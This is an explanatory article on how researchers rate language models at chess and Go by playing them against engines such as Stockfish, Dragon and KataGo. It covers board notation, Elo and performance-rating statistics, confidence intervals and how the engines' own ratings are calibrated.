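# Rating Language Models by Playing Board Games Against Engines of Known Strength

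## Why language models are tested on chess and Go

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) and appending it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models can play chess and Go because a player can write any move in a few characters, though their developers did not build them for board games. Researchers measure how well a model plays by setting it against an engine, a program built only to play one game, such as Stockfish for chess or KataGo for Go. If the engine has a rating, the results place the model on the same kind of scale that human players use.

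### The games and their notation

Go has fewer rules than chess and a much larger board. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black going first, and stones don't move once placed. Under the short rules of the American Go Association (1991), the empty points directly beside a stone are its liberties, connected stones of one colour share their liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures and removes it. The ko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The game normally ends when both players pass in succession, and the player with more surrounded territory, after subtracting stones lost to capture, wins. White also receives a fixed number of points, the komi, for moving second. The komi was 5.5 in the 1991 rules and is now 6.5 or 7.5 in most serious play, and the half point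 rules out a tie. A weaker player can take Black and place two to nine handicap stones before White's first move. Ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upward. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games.

To put either game to a language model, a tester has to turn the board into text. Chess players write a position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, as a single line. This is the starting position:

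`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The letters run row by row from Black's side of the board to White's, with capitals for the white pieces, and each 8 stands for a row of eight empty squares. The fields after the board give the side to move (w), the castling moves still available, the square for an en passant capture (none here) and two move counters. Portable Game Notation, or PGN, instead lists a game's moves, as in `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`. Engines generally use a plainer form of the same moves, `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`, which gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The format changes the task, because the reader of a PGN record has to work out where the pieces now stand, while a FEN line gives the whole board but not the moves that led to it.

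Go players identify a point by a column letter and a row number, such as Q16, near the upper right corner. Game files use the Smart Game Format, or SGF, in which `(;SZ[19]KM[7.5];B[pd];W[dp])` describes a game on a 19 by 19 board with a komi of 7.5, a black stone at Q16 and a white stone at D4. SGF counts rows from the top and uses every letter, while the usual coordinates count from the bottom and skip the letter I. A reply that mixes the two systems puts a stone on the wrong point, even if the intended move was good. Go also has no one-line position format as widely used as FEN is in chess, so a tester must list the moves or draw the board as 19 rows of characters.

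### How a model and an engine arrive at a move

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) gives a simple example of a language model choosing a move. A model trained on game records is given the line `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`. The last two characters are the square of a white bishop, so the model's next token is the square the bishop moves to. An answer of g2 would suggest that the model was not tracking the board correctly, since a white pawn stands there. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), a small model trained only to predict the next character of PGN records produced legal moves 99.8% of the time, although nobody had given it the rules.

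A tester can ask a general-purpose model for a move in ordinary words. The shortest prompt in *ChessArena* (2025), a chess testbed for language models, contains the model's colour, the FEN line, sometimes a list of legal moves, and an instruction to reply with only the best move. A "blindfold" version leaves out the board and gives only the opponent's latest move, so the model must reconstruct the position from the conversation. In both versions the model replies in text, and separate software has to extract the move, check that it is legal and update the board.

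A chess engine works differently, by combining a search with an evaluator (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). The search lists the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. The evaluator scores the positions at the end of these lines, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The engine then works backward from these scores, assuming each side picks its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning drops a line as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move the engine has already found.

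KataGo and other modern Go engines use Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning. The engine follows a path of these moves down the tree, evaluates one new position at the end, updates the average estimates along the path, and repeats. The number of positions KataGo examines before it moves is called its visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

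Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition and something like intuition. The contrast is fair as a description of scale, but language models can also do some search. Many current models write out long working before they answer, and that working can include lines of play. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, gave a language model two kinds of search. In external search, a separate program builds the tree and gets moves and evaluations from the model. In internal search, the model writes out a small search tree as text and picks a move from it. The external version considered roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, which Schultz and colleagues compare to a human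 player, while the AlphaZero engine used about 10,000 simulations. Their results establish that a text predictor can search, but they do not carry over to a chatbot because the model had trained on game data alone.

A program counts as an engine if its makers built it for one game, whether or not it searches. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, built their system on a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at a near-superhuman level without looking ahead.

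### From early chess programs to AlphaGo

In the 1910s, before there were digital computers, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres built *El Ajedrecista*, an automaton that played chess endgames with three pieces. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the complexity of chess and outlined a chess-playing machine. Alan Turing took up the idea in the same period. Chess became such a standard subject for experiments that researchers called it the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history as background to its own tests. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using alpha-beta search and a handwritten evaluation function.

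Computers took almost twenty years longer to beat top players at Go than at chess. A turn in Go can offer hundreds of legal moves, and programmers could not write a reliable rule for judging a position, so the search methods that worked for chess failed. Beginners could beat the best Go programs of the 1980s and 1990s. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing against itself. KataGo, a free program that David Wu first released in 2019, plays Go at a superhuman level on a personal computer, as Stockfish does for chess.

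These engines showed that a machine could beat the best human players, and they gave researchers opponents that are cheap to run and can play without rest. The engines can do nothing else, while language models have broad abilities and no special preparation for either game. Google announced a public platform for matches between models in August 2025 in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which acknowledged that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat every frontier model.

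### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, defined so that the difference between two ratings predicts the average score between the players. With a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, a player with rating R has an expected score of

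$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opponent}} - R)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points makes the exponent −0.5, and since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. This is the expected share of game points, not wins, so 76 points from 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The conversion table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) also gives .76 for any lead between 198 and 206 points.

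FIDE's regulations also call the scale arbitrary. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. A rating of 2000 therefore means little until one knows who else is in the pool, and 2000 on the chess website Lichess is not equivalent to 2000 from FIDE. To rate a model, a tester needs at least one opponent with a fixed rating, called an anchor. The tester then uses the formula in reverse to find the rating R that best fits the results.

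Go ratings need extra care. The European Go Federation's scale puts 1 dan at 2100 and spaces the amateur ranks 100 points apart. It resembles the chess scale but has a steeper curve. The chess formula gives a player with a 100-point lead an expected score of 64%. The European system gives a 1 kyu about 71% against a 2 kyu, and the American system gives about 83% for the same pairing. Ranks also vary by country, so a 2 kyu in one country may be a 5 kyu in another.

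### What makes the games attractive as tests

Chess and Go appeal as tests largely because nobody has to judge the answers. The rules are exact, a short program can enforce them, and checkmate or a count of territory settles the result. Google contrasts this with tests in which people vote for the answer they prefer, so their taste affects the score. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) add in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* that a game requires a model to make a series of decisions, track the state of play and carry out plans, which single questions rarely do.

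Small error rates matter more in a full game than in a test of separate positions. A chess game lasts about 40 moves a side and a Go game about 120, and one early blunder can lose the game even if every later move is good. Suppose that a model produces a legal move 99.8% of the time and that its errors are independent of one another. It would score 99.8% for legality on separate positions, but it would play 40 moves without an illegal one in about 92% of games, and 120 moves in about 79%.

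A tester can also choose an opponent of almost any strength. Kolasani and colleagues started their models against a player that picked legal moves at random, then moved the better ones on to a commercial chess engine with 25 skill settings. They argue that such a test need never become too easy, because the tester can always make the engine stronger. The result is a rating, which many people can interpret more easily than a percentage on an unfamiliar exam. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, against 2730 for the median Grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. Anyone who plays there can tell roughly how strong the models are from those ratings.

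Even a test that uses a ladder of engines can go out of date. Plomecka and colleagues point out that a one-time game benchmark goes stale as models, prompts and the surrounding software change, and that repeating it is costly when every model has to play every other. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, and Google planned more than a hundred matches for each pair on its platform. Engines with fixed ratings reduce this cost because a new model has to play only the engines.

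Chess and Go don't test how a model handles incomplete information, because both players see the whole board. Kelly gives this as the reason for adding poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to Google's platform. Google also makes the broader claim that planning in a game resembles the thinking needed in science and business, but a rating alone cannot confirm this hypothesis.

Another worry is that a model may find a good move because the same position, with the same answer, appeared in its training text. People have written about chess and Go for centuries, and language models learn from what people write. The chess model in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) learned from 16 million human games in the public Lichess database. The internet also has opening manuals, annotated matches and engine analysis for chess, and professional game records,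 joseki dictionaries (collections of standard corner sequences) and commentary for Go. Kolasani and colleagues reply that chess has so many possible continuations that a full game is hard to memorise. That is persuasive for the middle of a game but much less so for the opening, where players follow well-known lines for many moves. Researchers need experiments with unfamiliar positions to find out how much of a model's play is recall.

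## How a rating is computed from games against fixed opponents

A tester who rates a language model against engines keeps the engines' ratings fixed, whereas a chess federation adjusts both players' ratings after a game. The tester then finds the one rating that best fits the model's results. Any error in the engines' ratings therefore carries over into the model's rating.

### Finding the rating

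In game $i$ of a series, a model faces an engine with fixed rating $R_i$ and scores $S_i$, which is 1, 0.5 or 0. If the model's rating were $R$, the Elo formula would give it an expected score of $E_i(R)$ in that game.

The tester does not know $R$, but can work out how probable the whole set of results would be for each possible value. If there are no draws, $E_i$ is the chance of a win and $1 - E_i$ the chance of a loss. Multiplying these chances over all the games, and taking the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, gives

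$$\ell(R) = \sum_i \left[ S_i \ln E_i(R) + (1 - S_i) \ln (1 - E_i(R)) \right]$$

The best estimate is the value of $R$ at the top of this curve, where the slope is zero. Each $E_i$ rises with $R$ at the rate $(\ln 10/400)\,E_i(1 - E_i)$, and with that substitution the slope simplifies to

$$\frac{d\ell}{dR} = \frac{\ln 10}{400} \sum_i \left( S_i - E_i(R) \right)$$

The estimate is therefore the rating at which the model's expected total score equals its actual total score. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which chess players call a performance rating. Kolasani and colleagues use this equation in *LLM Chess* and count a draw as 0.5, although the derivation strictly covers only wins and losses.

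As an example, take engines rated 500, 750 and 1000. A model plays ten games against each and scores 8, 5 and 2 points, for a total of 15. A computer can solve the equation by trying different ratings:

| Trial rating | Expected against 500 | Expected against 750 | Expected against 1000 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 13.4 |
| 750 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| 800 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 16.6 |

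The answer is 750. There can be only one, because the expected total always rises with the trial rating.

The equation uses only the total score. A model that scored 5 points against each of the three engines would also be rated 750, although it would be odd for a player to do equally well against opponents rated 500 points apart. The separate scores are therefore worth checking along with the rating.

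### How precise the estimate is

If the curve $\ell(R)$ has a sharp peak, ratings even a little way from the best estimate would make the results much less probable. If the peak is broad, many ratings fit almost equally well. The Fisher information measures this sharpness:

$$I = \sum_i E_i (1 - E_i) \left( \frac{\ln 10}{400} \right)^2$$

The standard error is $1/\sqrt{I}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

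In the example, each game against the 750 engine adds 0.25 to the sum of $E_i(1 - E_i)$, and each of the other twenty games adds about 0.155, for a total of 5.60. Multiplying this by $(\ln 10/400)^2$, which is about 0.0000331, gives a Fisher information of 0.000186 and a standard error of 73 points. The rating is therefore 750 ± 144, or 606 to 894. A model at the bottom of that range would score about 30% against the 750 engine, and one at the top about 70%. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, halving the interval would take 120 games instead of thirty.

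### Choosing the opponents

The term $E_i(1 - E_i)$ is largest when the expected score is 0.5 and shrinks quickly as a game becomes more one-sided, so a tester learns little from a result that was nearly certain beforehand. The table shows the size of this effect when every opponent's rating differs from the model's by the same amount.

| Rating gap | Weaker side's expected score | 95% interval from 30 games | Games needed for ±50 |
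|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±124 | about 185 |
| 200 | 24% | ±146 | about 255 |
| 400 | 9% | ±216 | about 560 |
| 500 | 5% | ±277 | about 920 |

Even ±277 understates the uncertainty in the last row. A model facing engines 500 points stronger should score about 1.6 points in thirty games. If it scores 1, its estimated rating is 585 points below the engines, and if it scores 2, 458 below, so the result of one game can move the estimate by 127 points. With no draws, there is also about a one in five chance that the model loses all thirty games, in which case the equation gives no estimate.

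Kolasani and colleagues had OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, play against six settings of the Dragon engine with ratings from 250 to 1375. o3 scored 3% in its 33 games against the strongest setting, which were a sixth of the total but provided less than 3% of the information about its rating. Testers rarely know a model's level in advance, so it makes sense to start with a few games against a wide range of engines and then play most of the rest against engines where the model scores near 50%.

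Another reason to avoid mismatches is that the Elo formula predicts their results less well. *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68% in five years of human tournament games, whereas the formula predicts 76%. Under the formula, a 68% score corresponds to a lead of only 131 points. Among very strong engines, by contrast, Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* found that the higher-rated engine did better than predicted when the gap was large.

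It isn't clear which pattern a language model playing an engine should follow. The o3 results look more like the human pattern. The rating that best fits them predicts a score of 94% against the weakest Dragon setting and 46% against the fifth, but o3 scored 82% and 72%. The engine's ratings may be too widely spaced. o3 may also have lost some games for reasons unrelated to its opponent, since Kolasani and colleagues counted a timeout against Dragon as a loss. The formula gives an interval of about ±65 for this record, but that accounts only for the luck of a limited number of games, not for the poor fit.

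### Draws and repeated games

Draws make the true error smaller than the formula suggests. If $d$ is the probability of a draw, the variance of a single result is

$$E(1 - E) - \frac{d}{4}$$

and the standard formula leaves out the last term. In an even match with draws in half the games, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the interval from thirty games shrinks from ±124 to ±88. Berg found that equally rated humans above 2000 draw 35% to 55% of their games, and equally rated top engines 46% to 84%. Weak players generally draw less, so for most language models the correction has been small, but it will grow as they improve.

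Repetition has the opposite effect. The formula counts every game as new evidence, but if the model and the engine both always choose the same move in the same position, thirty games provide no more evidence than one. Kolasani and colleagues checked for this by playing 1,000 games between two Dragon settings. Game length and the material left on the board varied considerably, so the engine was not simply repeating itself. Language models can still be repetitive in the opening. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, noted that almost all the games in an exhibition between leading models began with the Sicilian Defence. Thirty games with similar openings are weaker evidence of a model's overall chess ability than thirty varied games. A tester can reduce the problem by starting games from different opening positions.

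### When a model loses every game

If a model loses every game, its actual total is zero, but its expected total is above zero at any finite rating, so no finite rating solves the equation. Lowering the rating always makes the losses more probable, so the estimate decreases without limit. If the model wins every game, the estimate increases without limit.

Kolasani and colleagues search for a rating only between 400 points below the weakest opponent and 400 above the strongest. Against a single engine, that range covers scores from about 9% to 91%. In their preliminary games against a player that moved at random, 35 models scored zero, and the researchers reported only why those models lost. Most had given too many invalid replies, and others had used up their turns without making a move.

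Saplin, who co-wrote *LLM Chess*, had the same problem with an earlier leaderboard, where no model won a game against the random player. That leaderboard instead ranked models by draws and listed their mistakes per 1,000 moves. Saplin acknowledged that most draws came from a 200-move limit, so the draws measured how reliably a model followed the instructions more than how well it played.

Assuming a starting rating for the model also solves the problem. The website chessbenchllm uses Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating, and starts every new player at 1500 with high uncertainty. Losses lower the rating by a finite amount, and the site allows negative ratings. After only a few games, however, the rating still depends partly on the initial 1500.

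A tester can also report an upper limit instead of a rating. A model with an expected score of 9.5% and no draws would lose thirty games in a row about one time in twenty. A tester who sees thirty straight losses can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the model is at least 390 points weaker than the engine.

### Correcting for colour

White moves first in chess and scores slightly more than half the points between equal players. The models in *LLM Chess* always played Black, so Kolasani and colleagues added 35 points to each rating. For o3 at its low setting, the rating calculated from the published scores is 723 before the correction and 758 after it.

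They justified the figure by saying that White scores about 54% against an equal opponent, which they equate to 35 points. On the Elo curve, however, 54% corresponds to

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{0.54}{0.46} \approx 28 \text{ points}$$

The difference arises because Kolasani and colleagues took the 35 points from *The Sonas Rating Formula* (Sonas, 2002), which replaced Elo's curve with a straight line fitted to human games. The line is less steep than the curve near 50%, so an advantage of four percentage points corresponds to more rating points. They then added the 35 points to ratings computed from the curve.

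In practice the seven-point mismatch hardly matters, because the interval is ±65 points or more, and 35 may even be a reasonable figure. Berg applied the Elo curve to about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000, many of them between unequal opponents, and found that White's advantage averaged 35 points. Among top engines it was 39.

A bigger uncertainty is whether either figure applies to language models, which play far below that level. Kolasani and colleagues tested two models with both colours against the random player. Grok 3 Mini scored 62% as Black and 78% as White, and o4-mini scored 73% and 83%. On the Elo curve, these are gains of about 140 and 100 points, while a 35-point correction implies a gain of 70. With thirty games for each colour, the difference between the observed and implied gains could easily be chance. Playing half the games with each colour largely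 removes the need for a correction.

### Adapting the method to Go

The same approach works for Go. A komi that includes a half point prevents draws, so the error formula needs no adjustment for them. A tester should still alternate colours, in case the komi is too large or too small for players at the model's level.

The tester needs the right curve to convert scores into rating gaps. If a model scores 71% against a 2 kyu anchor, it is one rank, or 100 points, stronger than the anchor on the European scale. The chess formula would give a gap of 156 points, which is too large by more than half a rank. The European curve is also steeper, which makes each game more informative. At that level, thirty even games give an interval of about ±80 points, a little less than one rank.

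Handicap stones let a tester use an engine that is much too strong for the model. If the tester adds stones until the model wins about half its games, each game gives nearly as much information as possible. The rating then depends on how many rating points a stone is worth. One rank per stone is only a rough rule for human amateurs, and it may not hold for a language model that wastes the advantage in its first few moves.

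### Why game-by-game updates can mislead

Federations usually do not solve the equation for a whole set of games. They update a player's rating after each game or event:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K(S - E)$$

The constant $K$ sets the size of each rating change. A player who scores half a point more than expected gains 5 points if $K$ is 10 and 16 points if it is 32. This method suits people because their strength changes over the years, and recent games are better evidence of their present strength. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve during a match, so there is no reason to count its later games more heavily.

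A rating updated after each game also depends on the order of the results. Suppose a model starts at 1500, plays ten games against a 1500 engine with $K$ at 32, and scores 5. If it wins the first five games and loses the rest, it finishes at about 1485. If the losses come first, it finishes at about 1515. The performance rating is 1500 in both cases. A small $K$ reduces this effect but makes the starting value matter for longer. With $K$ at 10, a model that starts 200 points too high would on average still be about 50 points too high after 100 games against opponents of its own strength.

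The choice of method made a large difference for ChessLLM, a language model that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained on positions paired with Stockfish's preferred moves. It played 100 games against each of three Stockfish skill levels, with up to ten attempts at producing a legal move each turn. Their paper, *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, used game-by-game updates and reported a rating of 1788. The last column below instead applies the performance-rating equation to each match, using the middle of Stockfish's stated range as the anchor.

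| Stockfish level | Stockfish's stated rating | ChessLLM's wins, draws, losses | Points | Published rating | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1350–1440 | 61, 10, 29 | 66 | 1632 | 1510 |
| 1 | 1450–1560 | 56, 7, 37 | 59.5 | 1753 | 1572 |
| 2 | 1570–1720 | 30, 1, 69 | 30.5 | 1788 | 1502 |

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, calculated a performance rating of 1530 from the three matches together and attributed the difference to the updates and their undisclosed $K$. ChessLLM scored 156 points in 300 games, and with the same mid-range anchors the equation also gives about 1530, with an interval of ±41.

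The published scores are also inconsistent with a rating of 1788. A player with that rating should score about 70% against Stockfish at level 2, but ChessLLM scored 30.5%. Based on these results, 1530 is a much better estimate. Zhang and colleagues give neither $K$ nor the starting rating, so nobody can reproduce their calculation.

### Rating models only against one another

In a closed pool, models play only each other, and none has an outside rating. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the expected-score formula to every pair and finds all the ratings at once. With no anchor, only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so someone has to choose where to set the scale. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes this step for a ranking of chatbots by users' votes. The site multiplies its scores by 400 and adds 1000, a "purely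 cosmetic transformation".

A model's rating therefore depends on which other players are in the pool. Three models might be rated 1400, 1500 and 1600 in a pool whose average is fixed at 1500. If a fourth model joins that is 300 points stronger than the best of them, the original three must drop to 1300, 1400 and 1500 to keep that average, even though they play no worse than before.

Kaggle Game Arena, Google's public platform, ranks its chess models in this way. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports that the organisers described more than 40 matches per pairing and an "Elo-like ranking". Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the table by February 2026. Their lead shows that they beat the other models, but not how they would do against a club player.

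The organisers published separate estimates on a human scale, including 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. According to the blog post *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (tontuftechies, 2025), these came from extra games against weak Stockfish levels, which would make them engine-anchored ratings. The post is second-hand and gives a different rating for o3 than Chessdom does, so the method needs confirmation from Kaggle.

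In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a closed pool of 20 models, called Qi Town, with chess as one of five games. Each model played every other model once at each game. They repeated the tournament three times in random order and averaged the Elo ratings. This dealt with the effect of match order, but because each model played only 19 matches at each game per tournament, the spread of the ratings still depends partly on $K$.

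Zhou and colleagues also looked for loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single rating per player cannot represent a real loop, so A's rating relative to B would depend on whether C was in the pool. They found an average of 8 loops in chess and 93 in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. These counts are weak evidence of real loops. One game between two similar models is close to a coin toss, so chance alone would produce many loops.

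The argument for closed pools is that they need no engine ratings and that opponents improve along with the models, so most games stay close enough to be informative. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, a Chess.com article on the Kaggle launch, quotes a description of matches between AI systems as an "objective & evergreen benchmark". A direct match can also show which of two models plays better without any assumption about Stockfish or human players.

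Fixed engines are better for tracking progress. A rating of 1500 against the same engines, under the same conditions, represents the same playing strength in two different years, even if every model from the first year has been retired. The rating can also be compared with human ratings, but the comparison is only as accurate as the engines' own ratings.

The two designs can be combined. On chessbenchllm, models play each other as well as engines with fixed ratings, including Maia, a family of networks trained to imitate human players of particular strengths. A model that has never played an engine can get an anchored rating by playing models that have. But if only a few games connect the models to the engines, the models' ratings may all be too high or too low on the human scale, even when thousands of games between the models have established their order.

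## Where the engines' own ratings come from

At full strength, Stockfish and KataGo are far too strong to tell language models apart, so a tester has to weaken them. The weakened version needs its own rating, which has to come from games against players with known ratings, either people on a website or other engines. The rating is relative to that pool of players.

### Weakening a chess engine

Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon 1, an engine from the makers of Komodo with 25 skill levels, and took its ratings from documentation that Larry Kaufman and Mark Lefler wrote in 2020. Level 1 is rated about 250, and each further level adds 125 points, so level $n$ has a rating of $250 + 125(n-1)$. That puts level 10 at 1375 and level 25 at 3250. These figures are estimates based on games on chess.com. The formula is used in place of 25 separate measurements, and a real engine's strength is unlikely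 to follow a straight line exactly.

Stockfish has two options for weaker play. The first, Skill Level, runs from 0 to 20. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the engine finds at least four candidate moves and adds a random bonus to the scores of the worse ones. The bonus is larger at lower levels, so the engine plays inferior moves more often. It chooses its move when its search depth in half-moves reaches the skill level plus one, so it looks one half-move ahead at level 0 and eleven at level 10. Tracking several candidates also leaves less search effort for the best one. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that tracking four moves lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 200 points in tests at full strength.

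The second option, UCI_Elo, lets the user request a rating, which the engine converts into a skill level. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the range is 1320 to 3190. The developers calibrated it in games with 120 seconds per player plus one second per move, and anchored it to "CCRL 40/4". CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, is a volunteer project that runs tournaments between engines. A UCI_Elo of 1500 is therefore an estimated rating relative to other engines, and no human games go into it directly.

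In July 2019 the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele made it possible to set fractional skill levels, because the whole-number steps were large. The step from level 10 to level 11 was worth about 143 points (VandeVondele 2019, *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207*). Two weeks later, VandeVondele added the UCI_Elo option and tested 17 settings in a tournament with two older engines, Goldfish and Sungorus (VandeVondele 2019, *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*). With Goldfish fixed at 2000, every setting came out within 45 points of its intended rating. The results matched CCRL less closely, as Goldfish and Sungorus finished 200 points apart in the tournament but were 300 apart on CCRL. VandeVondele called the anchoring "a bit weak".

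The calibration of Stockfish's strength setting later drifted. In the 2023 forum thread *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, JoAnn Peeler reported that Stockfish 15.1 had to be set to about 2150 to play like a 2700 engine on CCRL, while Dragon 3.2 needed an adjustment of only about 50 points. This was one user's informal test, but the Stockfish team did recalibrate the option for version 16, released that year. If a paper gives a Stockfish setting without the version number, readers could therefore misjudge the opponent's strength by hundreds of points.

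A tester can also weaken an engine by limiting its search. Bhaskar and colleagues used eight opponents, each with a fixed number of nodes, the positions an engine examines before it moves. Four were versions of Stockfish:

| Stockfish's search limit | Anchored rating |
|---|---|
| 10 nodes | 1978 |
| 100 nodes | 2085 |
| 1,000 nodes | 2597 |
| 3,000 nodes | 2838 |

The other four were networks that run on the Leela Chess Zero engine, with ratings from 2037 to 2865. Bhaskar and colleagues took the Leela networks' strength on Lichess as known and used it to put all eight opponents on the Lichess scale. Any error in that assumed strength would raise or lower the rating of every model they tested. A network's name is also not a reliable measure of its strength. The weakest Leela opponent, Maia-2200, is named for the rating of the players it imitates, but its anchored rating is 2037. A true 2200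 player should score about 72% against it.

### Chess ratings that look alike

Chess.com, Lichess, FIDE and CCRL rate different populations under different conditions, so no fixed number of points converts one scale into another, even though many of their ratings fall in the same range. Kolasani and colleagues give an average chess.com rating of 611 over 63 million players. FIDE's list does not go below 1400, so the average chess.com player could not appear on it. Lichess starts every newcomer at 1500. Ratings at the top can be almost the same, as in 2025, when Magnus Carlsen was rated 2839 on chess.com and 2831 by FIDE.

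Titled players' ratings give a rough comparison between the Lichess and FIDE scales. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median Lichess rating in fast games at 2730 for Grandmasters, 2560 for International Masters and 2470 for FIDE Masters, titles that FIDE awards at 2500, 2400 and 2300. Players' ratings change after they earn a title, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a strong player's Lichess rating is often 150 to 250 points higher than their FIDE rating. The rating of 2071 that Bhaskar and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol would probably be lower on FIDE's scale.

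Engine lists are further removed from human play. The CCRL (2026) blitz list for May covers almost two million games between 2,782 programs, with Stockfish 17.1 on top at 3792. On CCRL's slower list, the same engine is rated closer to 3600. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, argues that neither list is wrong, because the two pools are unconnected and each list ranks its own pool faithfully. Since the same organisation can give the same engine two ratings about 200 points apart, any agreement between a CCRL rating and a human rating is partly a coincidence of where each scale was set.

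Stockfish's developers say it has become almost impossible to place the full-strength engine on a human scale, because a person would have to play it long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. Weakened versions can play people, but someone has to organise the games. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, rated a chess-trained version of Llama at 2630 from games against Stockfish levels 0 to 10. They describe the model as stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters, but they also rightly warn that such ratings are not directly equivalent to FIDE's, which weakens the comparison.

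### Anchors for Go

KataGo's strength depends on the network file and the number of visits. The network that Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested in 2022 and 2023 was superhuman with 4,096 visits, and with no search it still played like one of the top 100 players in Europe. Reducing the visits therefore doesn't make KataGo play like a beginner, or even an average club player.

To fill the gap, David Wu released a version of KataGo's network trained on human games. The user chooses a rank, from about 18 kyu to 9 dan, and the network predicts the move a player of that rank would make. This gives a tester opponents across almost the whole amateur range, with mistakes that resemble human ones. As with Maia, the rank is that of the players in the training data, and the network's own results may differ. Choosing the most common move filters out individual blunders, which makes the network stronger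 than the people it imitates. Without search, however, it may be weaker than them in long capturing races, which require precise reading. Testers can find out which effect is larger only by playing the network against ranked people or other calibrated opponents.

GNU Go is an older free program that relies on handwritten rules and pattern matching. Estimates usually put it between 5 and 10 kyu. Its strength does not change, and CGOS, a server where Go programs play one another, long anchored its rating scale by fixing one version of GNU Go at 1800. The European scale starts from a different point, so a player rated 1800 on it is a 3 kyu, which is stronger than GNU Go.

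*Vision transformer* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calibrate a strong Go engine more carefully. The researchers trained a new engine and estimated its rating from games against KataGo. At 32,768 visits, its estimated rating was 3877 on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professionals. This is comparable to the strongest humans. They then put the engine on the public server KGS, where it ranked among the top players, and paid two professionals to play it. The engine won two of the three games. Three games are too few to confirm a rating of 3877, but together with the KGS games they would probably have exposed an error of several ranks.

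### From ranks and stones to rating points

A tester who knows an anchor's rank still has to convert it to a rating. The European scale puts 1 dan at 2100 and spaces ranks 100 points apart, so an 8 kyu, eight ranks lower, is rated 1300. These points are hard to compare with chess points because go rating formulas differ in the expected score they give for a one-rank difference. The European Go Federation's old formula gave a 1 kyu an expected score of about 71% against a 2 kyu, which corresponds to a gap of 156 Elo points on the chess curve. The formula in force since 2021 gives about 63%, or about 90 points, and the American system gives about 83%, or 275 points.

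The Elo gap between adjacent ranks also grows with strength. Beginners lose big groups by accident, so a player one rank weaker still wins many games. Strong players make fewer such mistakes, so the higher-ranked player wins more often. Converting ranks to Elo at a fixed rate will therefore overstate the gap between beginners or understate it between experts.

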